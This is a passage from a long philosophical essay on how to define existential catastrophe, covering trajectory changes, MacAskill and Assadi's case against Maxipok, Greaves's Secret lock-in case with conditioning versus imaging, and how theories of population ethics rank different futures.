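Ethics is harder to keep out when people have to decide what to do. Cremer and Kemp mention Bostrom's argument that humanity may need extremely thorough surveillance to protect itself from dangerous technology. Suppose global surveillance would lower the chance of extinction from 3% to 1%, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%. To judge it properly, we need both sets of figures and a view about how bad the dictatorship would be compared with extinction, because the extinction figures alone would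 make surveillance look like a success. Cremer and Kemp accept that judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires some existential ethics, and that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden.

Greaves is not convinced that existential catastrophe needs a descriptive definition. Scientists who dislike evaluative language could study particular events, such as AI helping a regime to stay in power permanently. The evaluative concept would then be needed only to explain why those events are worth studying. Cremer and Kemp propose something similar. Greaves also thinks that changing the definition mostly changes where disagreement about values appears. People with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those are, or agree on how bad existential catastrophes are and disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear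 reason to think that either makes for a better discussion.

She also explains how values get into descriptive definitions in general. People writing such a definition start with events that seem terrible to them and look for neutral words that pick those events out. Their choices depend on their beliefs about both values and facts. For example, someone who loves liberty and thinks surveillance could keep a tyranny in power forever might include "permanent world dictatorship" in the definition. Someone who loves liberty just as much but thinks all regimes fall within a few centuries would leave it out. Someone who cares only about wellbeing might object that the phrase also covers a kindly dictatorship.

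All three could still agree on whether a permanent dictatorship had begun, which is an advantage of descriptive wording. Such wording can also focus attention on the most important cases, which is why Greaves put "permanent" into her definition.

It also lets people with different values use the same research. Suppose a study finds that humanity has a 2% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship, a 20% chance of a stable plateau and a 10% chance of flourishing successors, with no overlap between them. Someone who worries only about extinction would put existential risk at 2%, and someone who also worries about dictatorship would put it at 7%. Bostrom would add the plateau, for a total of 27%. Someone who is happy with the plateau but wants *Homo sapiens* to survive would count extinction, dictatorship and successors, for a total of 17%. If the study had reported only a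 27% existential risk, the others could not have worked out their own figures from it.

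## The view that long-run harm comes in degrees

Everyone in that example sorts possible futures into existential catastrophes and the rest, and adds up the chances of the catastrophes. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that people who think this way overlook many ways to improve the long-run future, because a change can be permanent without being drastic.

Beckstead calls a lasting change in how good the future is a "trajectory change". Preventing extinction is an extreme example, but he also includes "any small but important change" in humanity's long-term development. The US Constitution may have caused one, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something else and later generations have found it hard to amend. The light bulb, by contrast, sped up progress without sending it in a new direction, because somebody else would soon have invented it if Edison hadn't.

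Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first starts from the enormous value the future could hold. Beckstead argued that a vast future makes every lasting improvement more valuable too. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord gives a simple way to check this. He draws humanity's history as a curve whose height is the value produced at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value. The value of the future is then its duration multiplied by its average value per year or century.

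Ord says most species in our position could look forward to 10,000 centuries. If each century is worth 10 units, the whole future is worth 100,000 units. Removing a 1% risk of immediate extinction adds 1,000 units in expectation. Permanently raising the value of each century from 10 to 10.1 also adds 1,000 units. If the future were a million times longer, both gains would be a million times larger, so the future's length is no reason to prefer one to the other.

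Beckstead didn't conclude that people should stop working on existential risk. Extinction is plainly a bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how many people are already working on each and how much more they could achieve.

### When likely futures fall into two groups

Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since getting stuck forever in a radically worse state is one. He also warned against weakening a principle to make it safer, because a principle weakened far enough would amount to the claim that people should do whatever is best, which is true but unhelpful. But he accepted that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures lie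 in between, people need a more complicated calculation.

Whether futures fall into two groups may depend on which feature we look at. MacAskill makes this point in a comment on Ord's chapter, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*. Humanity will plausibly either die out within the next thousand years or last for billions, so its duration is close to all or nothing. But the average value of the future could be anywhere between the best and worst possible. MacAskill concludes that it makes sense to concentrate on "drastic" changes in duration, but not in average value.

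Which of the two matters more depends partly on one's values. Someone who thinks a much smaller future population would be no great loss has more reason to improve the average. So does someone who expects another civilisation to put the same resources to equally good use if humanity disappears.

### Maxipok and the Dichotomy premise

In a 2026 piece for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's remark into an argument against his Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They say the main defence of the rule rests on a premise they call Dichotomy, which holds that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and that nothing anyone does can bring about a future in between.

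Suppose every bad future is worth between 0 and 1, and every good one between 98 and 100. Turning a bad future into a good one gains at least 97 units, while improving a good one gains at most 2. People who want to help the long-run future should then try to make a good future more likely, provided they can affect its probability at all.

MacAskill and Assadi also restate Maxipok as a claim that can be true or false. The claim is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible impact overall might need at least 88% of the greatest possible impact on existential risk.

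They find three defences of Dichotomy inadequate: that surviving societies converge on a nearly ideal form, that value has an upper limit which is easy to approach, and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others.

### Splitting an action's impact into two parts

An action can change the chance of an existential catastrophe, and it can change how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects. In their formula, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript *x* stands for the action, and *b* for a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's impact is

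(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

The first product is the action's "existential impact" and the second is its "trajectory impact".

They apply this to a case called "Strong World Government". Small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a future without the government is worth 1 as long as humanity survives, the impact of forming it is

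(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Someone who follows Maxipok would form the government, because it removes an existential risk and a loss of 5% is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. But forming it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Forming a world government would be the better choice if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%, so the case isn't an argument against world government in general.

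A believer in Dichotomy could say that the case is impossible. If every good future is worth between 98% and 100% of the best one, then no government that humanity survives under can reduce the value of the future by 5%. It must either do almost no lasting harm or destroy nearly all of that value. The case therefore can't settle the dispute over Dichotomy, though it shows what is at stake.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

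MacAskill and Assadi give two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may end up controlling different parts of the universe. If groups settle space roughly in proportion to their power at the time, some may use their share in the best way and others may waste theirs. The value of the whole would then depend on how much is controlled by groups that use their share well, which could be anything from almost none to almost all. Individuals might also split their resources between good causes and selfish ones.

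People could influence this division without preventing any catastrophe. Helping a better moral outlook gain 31% of the available resources instead of 30% would make the future slightly better forever.

The argument is most convincing if there are only a few groups. With thousands of independent groups, good and bad luck would tend to cancel out. For example, if each of 10,000 equal groups had a 30% chance of using its share well, the proportion used well would almost certainly be between 28% and 32%. Surviving futures would then be much alike, as Dichotomy requires, unless people could influence what most of the groups want. If people could raise every group's chance from 30% to 40%, perhaps by spreading better values before the groups separate, the future would be a third more valuable.

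The second argument is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, and someone who is unsure should not expect the future's value to fall only at one of two extremes. Suppose we give a 50% chance to a view on which the future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance to a view on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Then there is a 40% chance that the future is worth between 10 and 90.

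How much this matters depends on how confident we are in Dichotomy. In the world government case, suppose the government would reduce the value of the future by 5% if Dichotomy is false and do no lasting harm if it is true. Someone who is 50% confident in Dichotomy expects a loss of 2.5%, which outweighs the 1% risk of extinction. Someone who is 90% confident expects a loss of only 0.5% and should favour the government. The two options are equally good at 80% confidence, so uncertainty about Dichotomy weakens the case for Maxipok but doesn't always change the decision.

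MacAskill and Assadi consider a stronger reply. If the best futures would be far more valuable on a view that supports Dichotomy, that view could dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely to be true. They answer that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and that the same reasoning could let even more extreme views dominate. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a view on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as ordinary uses, and a 1% chance to a view on which it is 100,000 times as good. The second view contributes ten times as much to the expected value of the best use, and a still more extreme view could contribute even more. The total has no limit unless confidence falls fast enough as the views become more extreme.

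### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

Maxipok might still be good advice if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might disappear over millions of years, however momentous these events seemed to the people living through them. MacAskill and Assadi call this view "persistence skepticism".

They point out that if all effects short of extinction fade, this would support a different rule, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. The effects of a dictatorship would fade too, so nobody would need to treat it as an existential catastrophe. An AI takeover might not count either, even if it killed every human, because the machines would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk, so followers of the new rule would have very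 different priorities from his.

MacAskill and Assadi also reject the view itself. They define lock-in as civilisation entering, or starting to drift towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It could happen, for example, if people gave the job of enforcing a constitution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Human officials die and their successors may have other ideas, but AGI systems can store exact copies of themselves in many places and reload the originals to check that their goals haven't changed.

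Space settlement is the other mechanism they find most plausible. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The group could put up clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of space might then last indefinitely, along with each group's values.

Short-lived events could matter in the long run because of what they lead to. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, gives the example of a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of ruling for another twenty, and by then has AGI and can rule forever.

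These mechanisms show how a change could last, but the amount of harm depends heavily on how long it lasts. In the world government case, the harm outweighs the 1% risk of extinction only if it lasts for more than a fifth of humanity's future. If humanity would otherwise have a million equally valuable years, authoritarian rule would have to continue for more than 200,000 of them. An AI that preserves the exact text of a constitution could still come to read it differently as it learns more about the world. Even if some early choices last forever, people need to know which choices would make the future better. Someone at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 could have guessed that the document would matter for a long time without being able to say which clauses would do good two centuries later.

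### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, so one invented case can't refute it. To judge it, we have to ask how often it leads people to good decisions and whether they would do better with another rule.

For that purpose, a weaker version of Dichotomy might be enough. Perhaps some lock-ins would make the future 5% worse, but most foreseeable ones would destroy at least 90% of its value. Reducing existential risk would then usually be the right aim, and a world government that made the future exactly 5% worse would be a rare exception. MacAskill and Assadi's case against strict Dichotomy doesn't rule this out.

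People with different values can also cooperate more easily on Maxipok. Rival governments can agree not to do things that would kill everyone, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should guide a permanent world constitution. A government that tried to improve the long-run trajectory according to its own values might seem like a threat to the others.

However, Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that people now treat Maxipok as a principle although nobody has rigorously defended it as one. MacAskill and Assadi likewise say that, in their experience, people commonly use the two-group picture to justify concentrating on existential risk. If so, they are objecting to a view that people do hold, even if it isn't quite what Bostrom wrote.

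A reader of Forethought's summary article objects that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. They may not know, for instance, whether to slow AI development or to press on, hoping to make AI safe before somebody less careful builds it. This is a serious practical problem, but it is at least as serious for trajectory changes, because anyone trying to make the future 5% better has to predict the effects of an action and also judge which futures are better among those where humanity survives.

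### Small steps below the threshold

As with the earlier run of four 40% losses, much smaller losses can add up to a ruined future without any of them counting as an existential catastrophe. If ten events in a row each destroy 20.6% of the expected value that remains, the fraction left at the end is

(1 − 0.206)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.10.

That is a loss of 90%. Lowering the threshold only means that it takes more steps.

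| Size of each loss | Number of losses needed to destroy 90% |
|---|---|
| 20.6% | 10 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a similar danger, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event". That definition might cover the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it excludes the ten equal losses.

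Whether the ten losses make up one long catastrophe again depends on how we divide history into events. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses this difficulty on a smaller scale. A train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Traffic accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few people would call that a catastrophe. If a government raised the speed limit and this caused 155 extra deaths over four months, however, we might well count those deaths as one outcome, and a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, ten losses might be an existential catastrophe if they all followed from one treaty, but might not be if their causes were unrelated.

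Another solution is to compare two dates instead of looking at events. Greaves considers a definition on which an existential catastrophe happens *between* two times if the expected value is much lower at the later one. This covers the ten losses if the period includes most of them. But it no longer identifies anything that people could have prevented. To do that, they still need to look at each of the ten losses, including the first, which left almost 80% of the value intact.

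### Keeping, widening or dropping the category

MacAskill and Assadi want to widen the focus to what they call "grand challenges". These are events in which people's decisions could raise or lower the expected value of life from Earth by 0.1% or more. The world government case qualifies, because the choice changes expected value by about 4%. Their other examples include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and the institutions in place when AGI arrives.

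Some of their proposals would delay a lock-in, such as having major treaties lapse unless countries renew them, or temporarily banning claims to resources beyond the Earth. Others would improve whatever gets locked in, for example by preventing a single company or country from gaining control of AGI. None of these proposals requires deciding whether a bad outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

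Grand challenges have a threshold too, so about 2,300 losses of just under 0.1% could destroy 90% of the future's value without any of them counting as a grand challenge. This problem matters less than it does for existential catastrophes, because a slow decline is more likely to include at least one loss of 0.1% than one of 50%. But the wider category is hard to apply, because very few people could say whether a particular space treaty will change the value of the whole future by 0.2% or by 0.02%.

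Arepo would rather drop most of these categories and talk directly about expected value. Arepo argues that separate categories suit things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, but are misleading for things that differ mainly in size, like hills and mountains. Even the 2008 financial crisis may have made humanity's early extinction slightly more likely, so no clear line separates the setbacks that threaten the long-run future from those that don't. Arepo would also treat how long civilisation will last and how good life in it will be as separate questions, much as MacAskill does.

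This view fits the theory of expected value well. As Stefánsson explains, someone who always chooses the option with the greatest expected utility needs no special category for catastrophes. Catastrophic outcomes already lower expected utility, and crossing a threshold doesn't lower it further. Suppose that a policy makes a future worth 30 ten percentage points less likely, and one worth 100 more likely by the same amount. The policy adds 7 units of expected value. It reduces existential risk if the threshold is a 50% loss of value, and is only a trajectory change if the threshold is a 90% loss, but the gain is the same either way.

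People still need to decide which events to study before they can estimate anything, and the term "existential catastrophe" helps with that. Extinction is the strongest case for keeping a separate category, because it differs in kind from the alternatives. The case is weaker for dictatorships and other futures in which humanity survives, which can fall short of what was possible by any amount. For these, reporting how much value is at stake would be more informative than saying which side of a threshold they fall on.

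Measuring harm by degrees does make agreement about values harder. Suppose one person thinks the world government would make the future 0.5% worse, because people would be nearly as happy as before, and another thinks 5%, because freedom and diversity matter a great deal. They agree it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. But it would remove a 1% risk of extinction, so the first person should support it and the second should oppose it.

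## Whose probabilities count, and at what time

Expected value depends on probabilities as well as on a theory of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* distinguishes three meanings of "probability".

A personal credence is how confident someone is of a claim, as when a person in Canberra thinks it will probably rain this week. An evidential probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. For example, geological data may make a major earthquake in California probable even if the people who hold the data have never considered the possibility. An objective chance is a feature of the world itself, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay within 10,000 years.

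The three can be very different. Suppose a regime has just taken over the world, and its machines have already made escape impossible. The objective chance of escape is zero. The evidence available to the public might still support a 90% probability of escape, and a despondent citizen might put it at 20%.

Greaves prefers evidential probabilities. These depend on who is judging and when, since people have different evidence and acquire more of it over time. She accepts this and leaves open who the judge should be. The judge could be whoever is speaking, or perhaps "humanity as a whole", though it is unclear whether humanity knows a secret that only six officials know.

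Evidence also may not always support one particular probability. The encyclopedia describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we know nothing else, we might treat every length as equally likely, which gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under half a foot. But if we treat every volume as equally likely, that probability is 1/8.

Estimates about regimes can have the same problem. Suppose we know only that regimes of a certain kind last between 100 and 10,000 years on average, so their chance of falling in any year is between 1% and 0.01%. If every average lifespan in that range is equally likely, there is about a 50% probability that the average is over 5,000 years. If instead every yearly chance is equally likely, that probability is about 1%. Greaves accepts that if the same evidence permits different probabilities, there may be no definite answer to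 whether some events are existential catastrophes.

### A pessimist and an optimist

Suppose the future is worth 100 if things go well and 0 if they don't. A pessimist thinks things have a 5% chance of going well, which gives the future an expected value of 5. An optimist puts the chance at 90%, for an expected value of 90. Both believe that a certain war would lower the chance by four percentage points.

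The pessimist and the optimist agree that the war would reduce expected value by 4 units. For the pessimist, this is 80% of the expected value before the war, so the war is an existential catastrophe if the threshold fraction is 50%. For the optimist, it is about 4%, well below the threshold.

Now suppose they are considering a worse war, which would destroy four fifths of whatever chance humanity has.

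| | Pessimist's loss | Optimist's loss |
|---|---|---|
| War that lowers the chance by four percentage points | 4 units (80%) | 4 units (4%) |
| War that destroys four fifths of the chance | 4 units (80%) | 72 units (80%) |

The optimist and the pessimist would both call the second war an existential catastrophe, but the optimist has eighteen times as much reason to prevent it. They have equally strong reasons to prevent the first war, though only the pessimist would call it an existential catastrophe. This difference in labels would affect their decisions only if they followed a rule that gives priority to existential catastrophes as such, like Maxipok. In that case, only the pessimist would put preventing the first war ahead of almost everything else.

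### Why a fall in expectations is not the test

Greaves shows that the most obvious test for an existential catastrophe misses some existential catastrophes and includes things that aren't catastrophes at all. Under this test, an event counts if the person judging expects much less value from the future after the event than before it.

A definition based on what people expect after an event misses extinction, because nobody is left to expect anything. It also misses a permanent dictatorship if people never learn that it is permanent and reasonably go on believing that freedom will come soon. If they learn the truth years later, their expectations collapse then, although nothing else about their situation has changed. Using personal credences makes the problem worse, because somebody might become far more pessimistic about humanity after a bad day or, in Greaves's example, a tingle in the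 little finger.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the example of learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Someone who had hoped that our descendants would settle billions of galaxies might lose most of the value they expected just by learning this.

Readers of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement raised the same problem in 2015. One pointed out that if states of knowledge count, learning that a comet will probably hit the Earth is itself a catastrophe we should avoid. Another remarked that we could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

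That would be terrible advice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a comet is on its way, and it will kill everyone unless astronomers find it in time. If they do find it, there is a 30% chance of deflecting it. If the future is worth 100 as long as humanity survives, the expected value without a search is 99. With a search that is sure to find any comet, it is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 30 = 99.3.

Finding a comet would reduce the expected value from 99.3 to 30, a loss of 70%. But the search is still worth doing, because it makes survival more likely.

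### Secret lock-in

Greaves's solution is to take the probabilities that someone has at a particular time and ask how they would change if we suppose that the event happens. Nobody has to survive the event to do this calculation, so extinction is no longer a problem for the definition. But there are two ways to suppose that an event happens, and they can give opposite answers.

She illustrates this with a case called "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Would it be an existential catastrophe if everyone else found out?

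Suppose that, on the public's evidence after the takeover, there is a 10% probability that the regime is locked in. The future is worth 1 if it is and 100 if it isn't, so the expected value is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1.

One way to suppose that people discover the lock-in is *conditioning*, which means ruling out every possibility in which they don't. Imagine 100 equally likely possibilities, ten of which include a lock-in. People find compelling evidence of lock-in in five of those ten, and never find such evidence when there is no lock-in. Conditioning leaves only those five possibilities. The future is worth 1 in each of them, so the expected value falls from 90.1 to 1. The discovery therefore counts as an existential catastrophe.

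The other way, *counterfactual imaging*, keeps all 100 possibilities and changes each one just enough for the discovery to happen, leaving alone everything that the discovery wouldn't affect. In the ten possibilities with a lock-in, people find evidence of it. In the other 90 they also find compelling evidence, but it is misleading, perhaps because the regime forged it. Those 90 still have no lock-in, so the future in each is still worth 100. The expected value remains 90.1, so the discovery is not an existential catastrophe.

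*Decision and foreknowledge*, a paper on decision theory, describes imaging more formally as a function that takes a possible world and an act, and returns probabilities for the worlds that the act would tend to bring about. This allows for acts with uncertain results, such as tossing a coin.

Imaging counts only what an event would cause and ignores reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. This can seem wrong at first, because it is natural to say, "If people found proof of a lock-in, the regime would probably be locked in." Finding proof would be a reason to think that the regime was already locked in, but it wouldn't cause the lock-in, just as a positive test for a disease doesn't make the patient ill.

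Bad news can still be an existential catastrophe under imaging if it does enough harm. Suppose the resistance would give up after seeing the evidence, and this would let the regime become permanent in 60 of the 90 possibilities where it isn't yet. Then the expected value would be

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7,

which is a loss of 66%. The discovery would then be an existential catastrophe because of the despair it caused.

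Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over. But if the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, the takeover reduces it only to 90.1 on the public's evidence, a loss of less than 10%. We can count the takeover as an existential catastrophe in two ways. We can consider the more specific event of a takeover *that is locked in*, which reduces the expected value to 1. Or we can use the evidence of the inner core, who know about the lock-in. For them, the expected value is 1 as soon as they take power, and the public's discovery doesn't change it, even under conditioning.

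The choice between conditioning and imaging also arises for the imagined extinction that Greaves uses as a baseline. If all humans vanished painlessly tonight, that would be strong evidence that very powerful aliens exist. Conditioning would therefore add the value of those aliens' lives to the baseline, even though our extinction didn't cause them to exist. Imaging avoids this, and Greaves thinks it is arguably the better choice here too.

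### The parallel with Newcomb's problem

Greaves compares Secret lock-in with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted you would take both.

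Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we use conditioning, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

while taking both has an expected value of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Taking one box looks far better, because it is a sign that the million is there. But your choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. Under imaging, the probability that the box is full is the same whatever you choose, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

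In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news about the prediction but doesn't cause it, just as the discovery in Secret lock-in is bad news about the regime but doesn't cause the lock-in. The philosopher David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981), which Greaves cites for imaging, uses this and similar cases to argue that a theory of rational choice has to take causes into account.

People who take only one box usually leave richer, and some philosophers think this is enough to show that you should take one. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the puzzle rewards irrational people. But someone who would take one box can still accept imaging as part of a definition of existential catastrophe. They judge a choice partly by what it is a sign of, but this doesn't commit them to calling every sign of a disaster a disaster.

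Greaves doesn't think conditioning is plainly wrong either. Counting the discovery as an existential catastrophe needn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, because people can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. Suppose a perfect test would show whether the regime is locked in, with a 10% chance that the expected value will fall to 1 and a 90% chance that it will rise to 100. The average is still 90.1, so banning the test would gain nothing. But a person who followed Maxipok literally would have a reason to ban it if they used conditioning, rather than imaging, to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe. The ban would reduce the probability of a "catastrophic" discovery from 10% to zero.

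### Objective chances

A definition that uses objective chances requires no suppositions. The chance of escape may fall almost to zero when the regime takes over, whether or not anybody notices, so we can compare the expected value before and after the takeover. The discovery is then not a catastrophe, because the chance of escape was already as low as it could be.

In their report, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say only that they are "thinking of objective probabilities". In the online discussion, one of them explains that they chose objective probabilities so that discoveries wouldn't count as catastrophes, and that they didn't want to commit to any particular theory of what such probabilities are. This co-author suggests something like an average of the credences of many hypothetical observers. A reader replies that averaging subjective opinions can't produce anything objective. The co-author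 then suggests imagining a single outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed".

This observer can't be perfectly informed, because then nothing might ever count as an existential catastrophe. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact position and motion of every particle already settle the whole future. The future that actually happens then has a chance of 1 at all times, so the expected value never changes, even when humanity goes extinct. Greaves rejects using the chances of fundamental physics partly for this reason.

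Greaves suggests instead using chances from a higher level of description, which she calls "macrotheoretical" chances. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads in the ordinary sense, even if physics determines how it will land. In a similar sense, President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

But there are many levels above fundamental physics, including chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences, and they may give different chances. Suppose political scientists describe the new regime by its institutions and find that 90% of similar regimes fall. Engineers include the machines that guard it in their description and find that it has almost no chance of falling. The takeover is an existential catastrophe on the engineers' description but not on the political scientists'. Using a well-informed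 outside observer raises the same difficulty, since we have to decide whether that observer knows about the machines.

Greaves thinks that one level of description might be the right one for this purpose, or that whether something is an existential catastrophe might depend on the level. She finds both ideas plausible but undeveloped. She leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging, mainly because having to choose a level seems "unhelpfully complicated", but says others could reasonably prefer chances.

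Ord also moved away from objective probabilities, at least for stating the size of a risk. In *The Precipice*, he uses the credence that humanity should have, given its best evidence. We can't estimate existential risk from how often existential catastrophes have happened, because they can happen only once.

### Catastrophes that everyone already knows about

Evidential probabilities have a drawback of their own, which Greaves calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, and everyone has known about it ever since. In 2023, somebody asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so the expected value of the future is 1. This value stays the same when we suppose that the takeover happened, whether we use conditioning or imaging, so the takeover seems not to have been an existential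 catastrophe.

One answer is that whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on the time from which we judge it. Greaves suggests that when people in 2023 ask whether the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe, they should use the evidence available before it happened, or before anything had determined that it would happen.

The second part of that condition is necessary because people may see a disaster coming. Suppose that by 2009 the evidence already made the takeover 99% likely, and the future would otherwise have been worth 100. The expected value in 2009 was

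0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

The takeover reduced this to 1, a loss of slightly less than half, so it doesn't meet even a 50% threshold on the evidence of 2009. We have to go back to a time when people still had good reason for hope, and there may be no sharp line between that time and the years when the disaster was nearly certain.

Greaves's other answer is that philosophers of science already have a very similar problem. In Bayesian accounts of science, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. But Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already been certain of for decades, so the oddity couldn't raise the theory's probability. Yet it seems to be excellent evidence for the theory. Greaves thinks this "problem of old evidence" must have some solution, and that a similar one will work for old catastrophes. This is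 a reason not to abandon evidential probabilities too quickly, but it doesn't tell us how to judge the takeover in the meantime.

A definition based on objective chances avoids the problem. The chance of a good future was lower in 2011 than in 2009, and what people know in 2023 doesn't change that.

### Which puzzles affect decisions

The problem of old catastrophes affects only how the word is used, since nobody can prevent something that happened in 2010. The choice between evidential probabilities and objective chances also makes little difference to decisions, because people can't act on chances they don't know. Someone who is 10% confident that a regime has no chance of falling, and 90% confident that it is sure to fall, will still give the future an expected value of 90.1.

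It matters much more whether the evidence supports a decision-maker's probabilities. The helper in the road-crossing case does nothing wrong even if a dictatorship eventually results, because no available evidence pointed to it. But a government that ignores clear signs of danger can't excuse itself by saying that its credence in a disaster was low. This is a good reason to use evidential probabilities rather than personal credences when giving advice.

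Thinking about the evidence takes time, too. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that it sounds odd to say, "I'm 50% confident that I'm more than 90% confident that this would be a catastrophe." It makes more sense to say there is a 50% chance that you would be more than 90% confident after thinking about it for six months. On this approach, people who already have all the evidence they need can still be uncertain whether an event would be an existential catastrophe.

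Forecasters also have a practical problem, because they need questions that someone can eventually settle. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg describes a team that wanted its forecasting questions to stay close to Ord's definition. After interviewing experts, the team struggled to find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had begun or humanity had lost its long-term potential. Secret lock-in is an especially hard case. Someone who correctly predicted a permanent dictatorship might never get credit, because the only people who knew it had happened would be keeping it secret.

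## What different theories of value count as an existential catastrophe

People who agree about every fact and probability can still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes, because they value the outcomes differently. Keeping the outcomes fixed and changing only the theory of value is the easiest way to see how much this matters.

Suppose humanity can expect a future of 10<sup>20</sup> lives, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. To leave out probabilities, assume this future is certain unless something prevents it. Humanity might instead get stuck on a plateau, with 10<sup>14</sup> lives in total, also at welfare 10. That is eight billion people at a time for a little over a million years. It might also end up in a crowded future of 10<sup>21</sup> lives at welfare 1, or go extinct now.

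### Adding lives up and averaging them

On the total view, the expected future is worth 10<sup>20</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>21</sup> units. The plateau is worth 10<sup>15</sup>, a loss of 99.9999%, so it is an existential catastrophe on any proposed threshold. The crowded future is also worth 10<sup>21</sup>, so nothing has been lost. If it had ten times as many people, it would be ten times as good as the expected future. This is a version of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. The online guide *Population Ethics* describes this conclusion as the most prominent objection to the total view.

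On the average view, an outcome is as good as the average welfare of the people in it. If we ignore everyone who has already lived, the plateau scores 10, the same as the expected future, and loses nothing. The crowded future scores 1. If an empty future scores 0, that is a loss of 90%, which passes a threshold of 50% and falls exactly on the line at 90%. (The zero is a stipulation, because nobody can take the average of no lives.)

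The result changes if we also count past people, even though they are dead in every case. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at an average of 3. Extinction now would leave the average at 3, so the value of humanity's future is 10 minus 3, or 7. The crowded future would lower the average from 10 to 1, a loss of 9, or 129% of that value, which makes it worse than extinction.

A critical-level theory counts only the welfare above some fixed level and subtracts any shortfall below it. Philosophers usually adopt a positive level in order to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If the level is 2, the expected future is worth 10<sup>20</sup> × 8 and the plateau 10<sup>14</sup> × 8, so the plateau is as great a loss as on the total view. The crowded future is worth

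10<sup>21</sup> × (1 − 2) = −10<sup>21</sup>,

which is far worse than extinction and a loss of 225%. Even a critical level of 0.6 would make the crowded future an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%.

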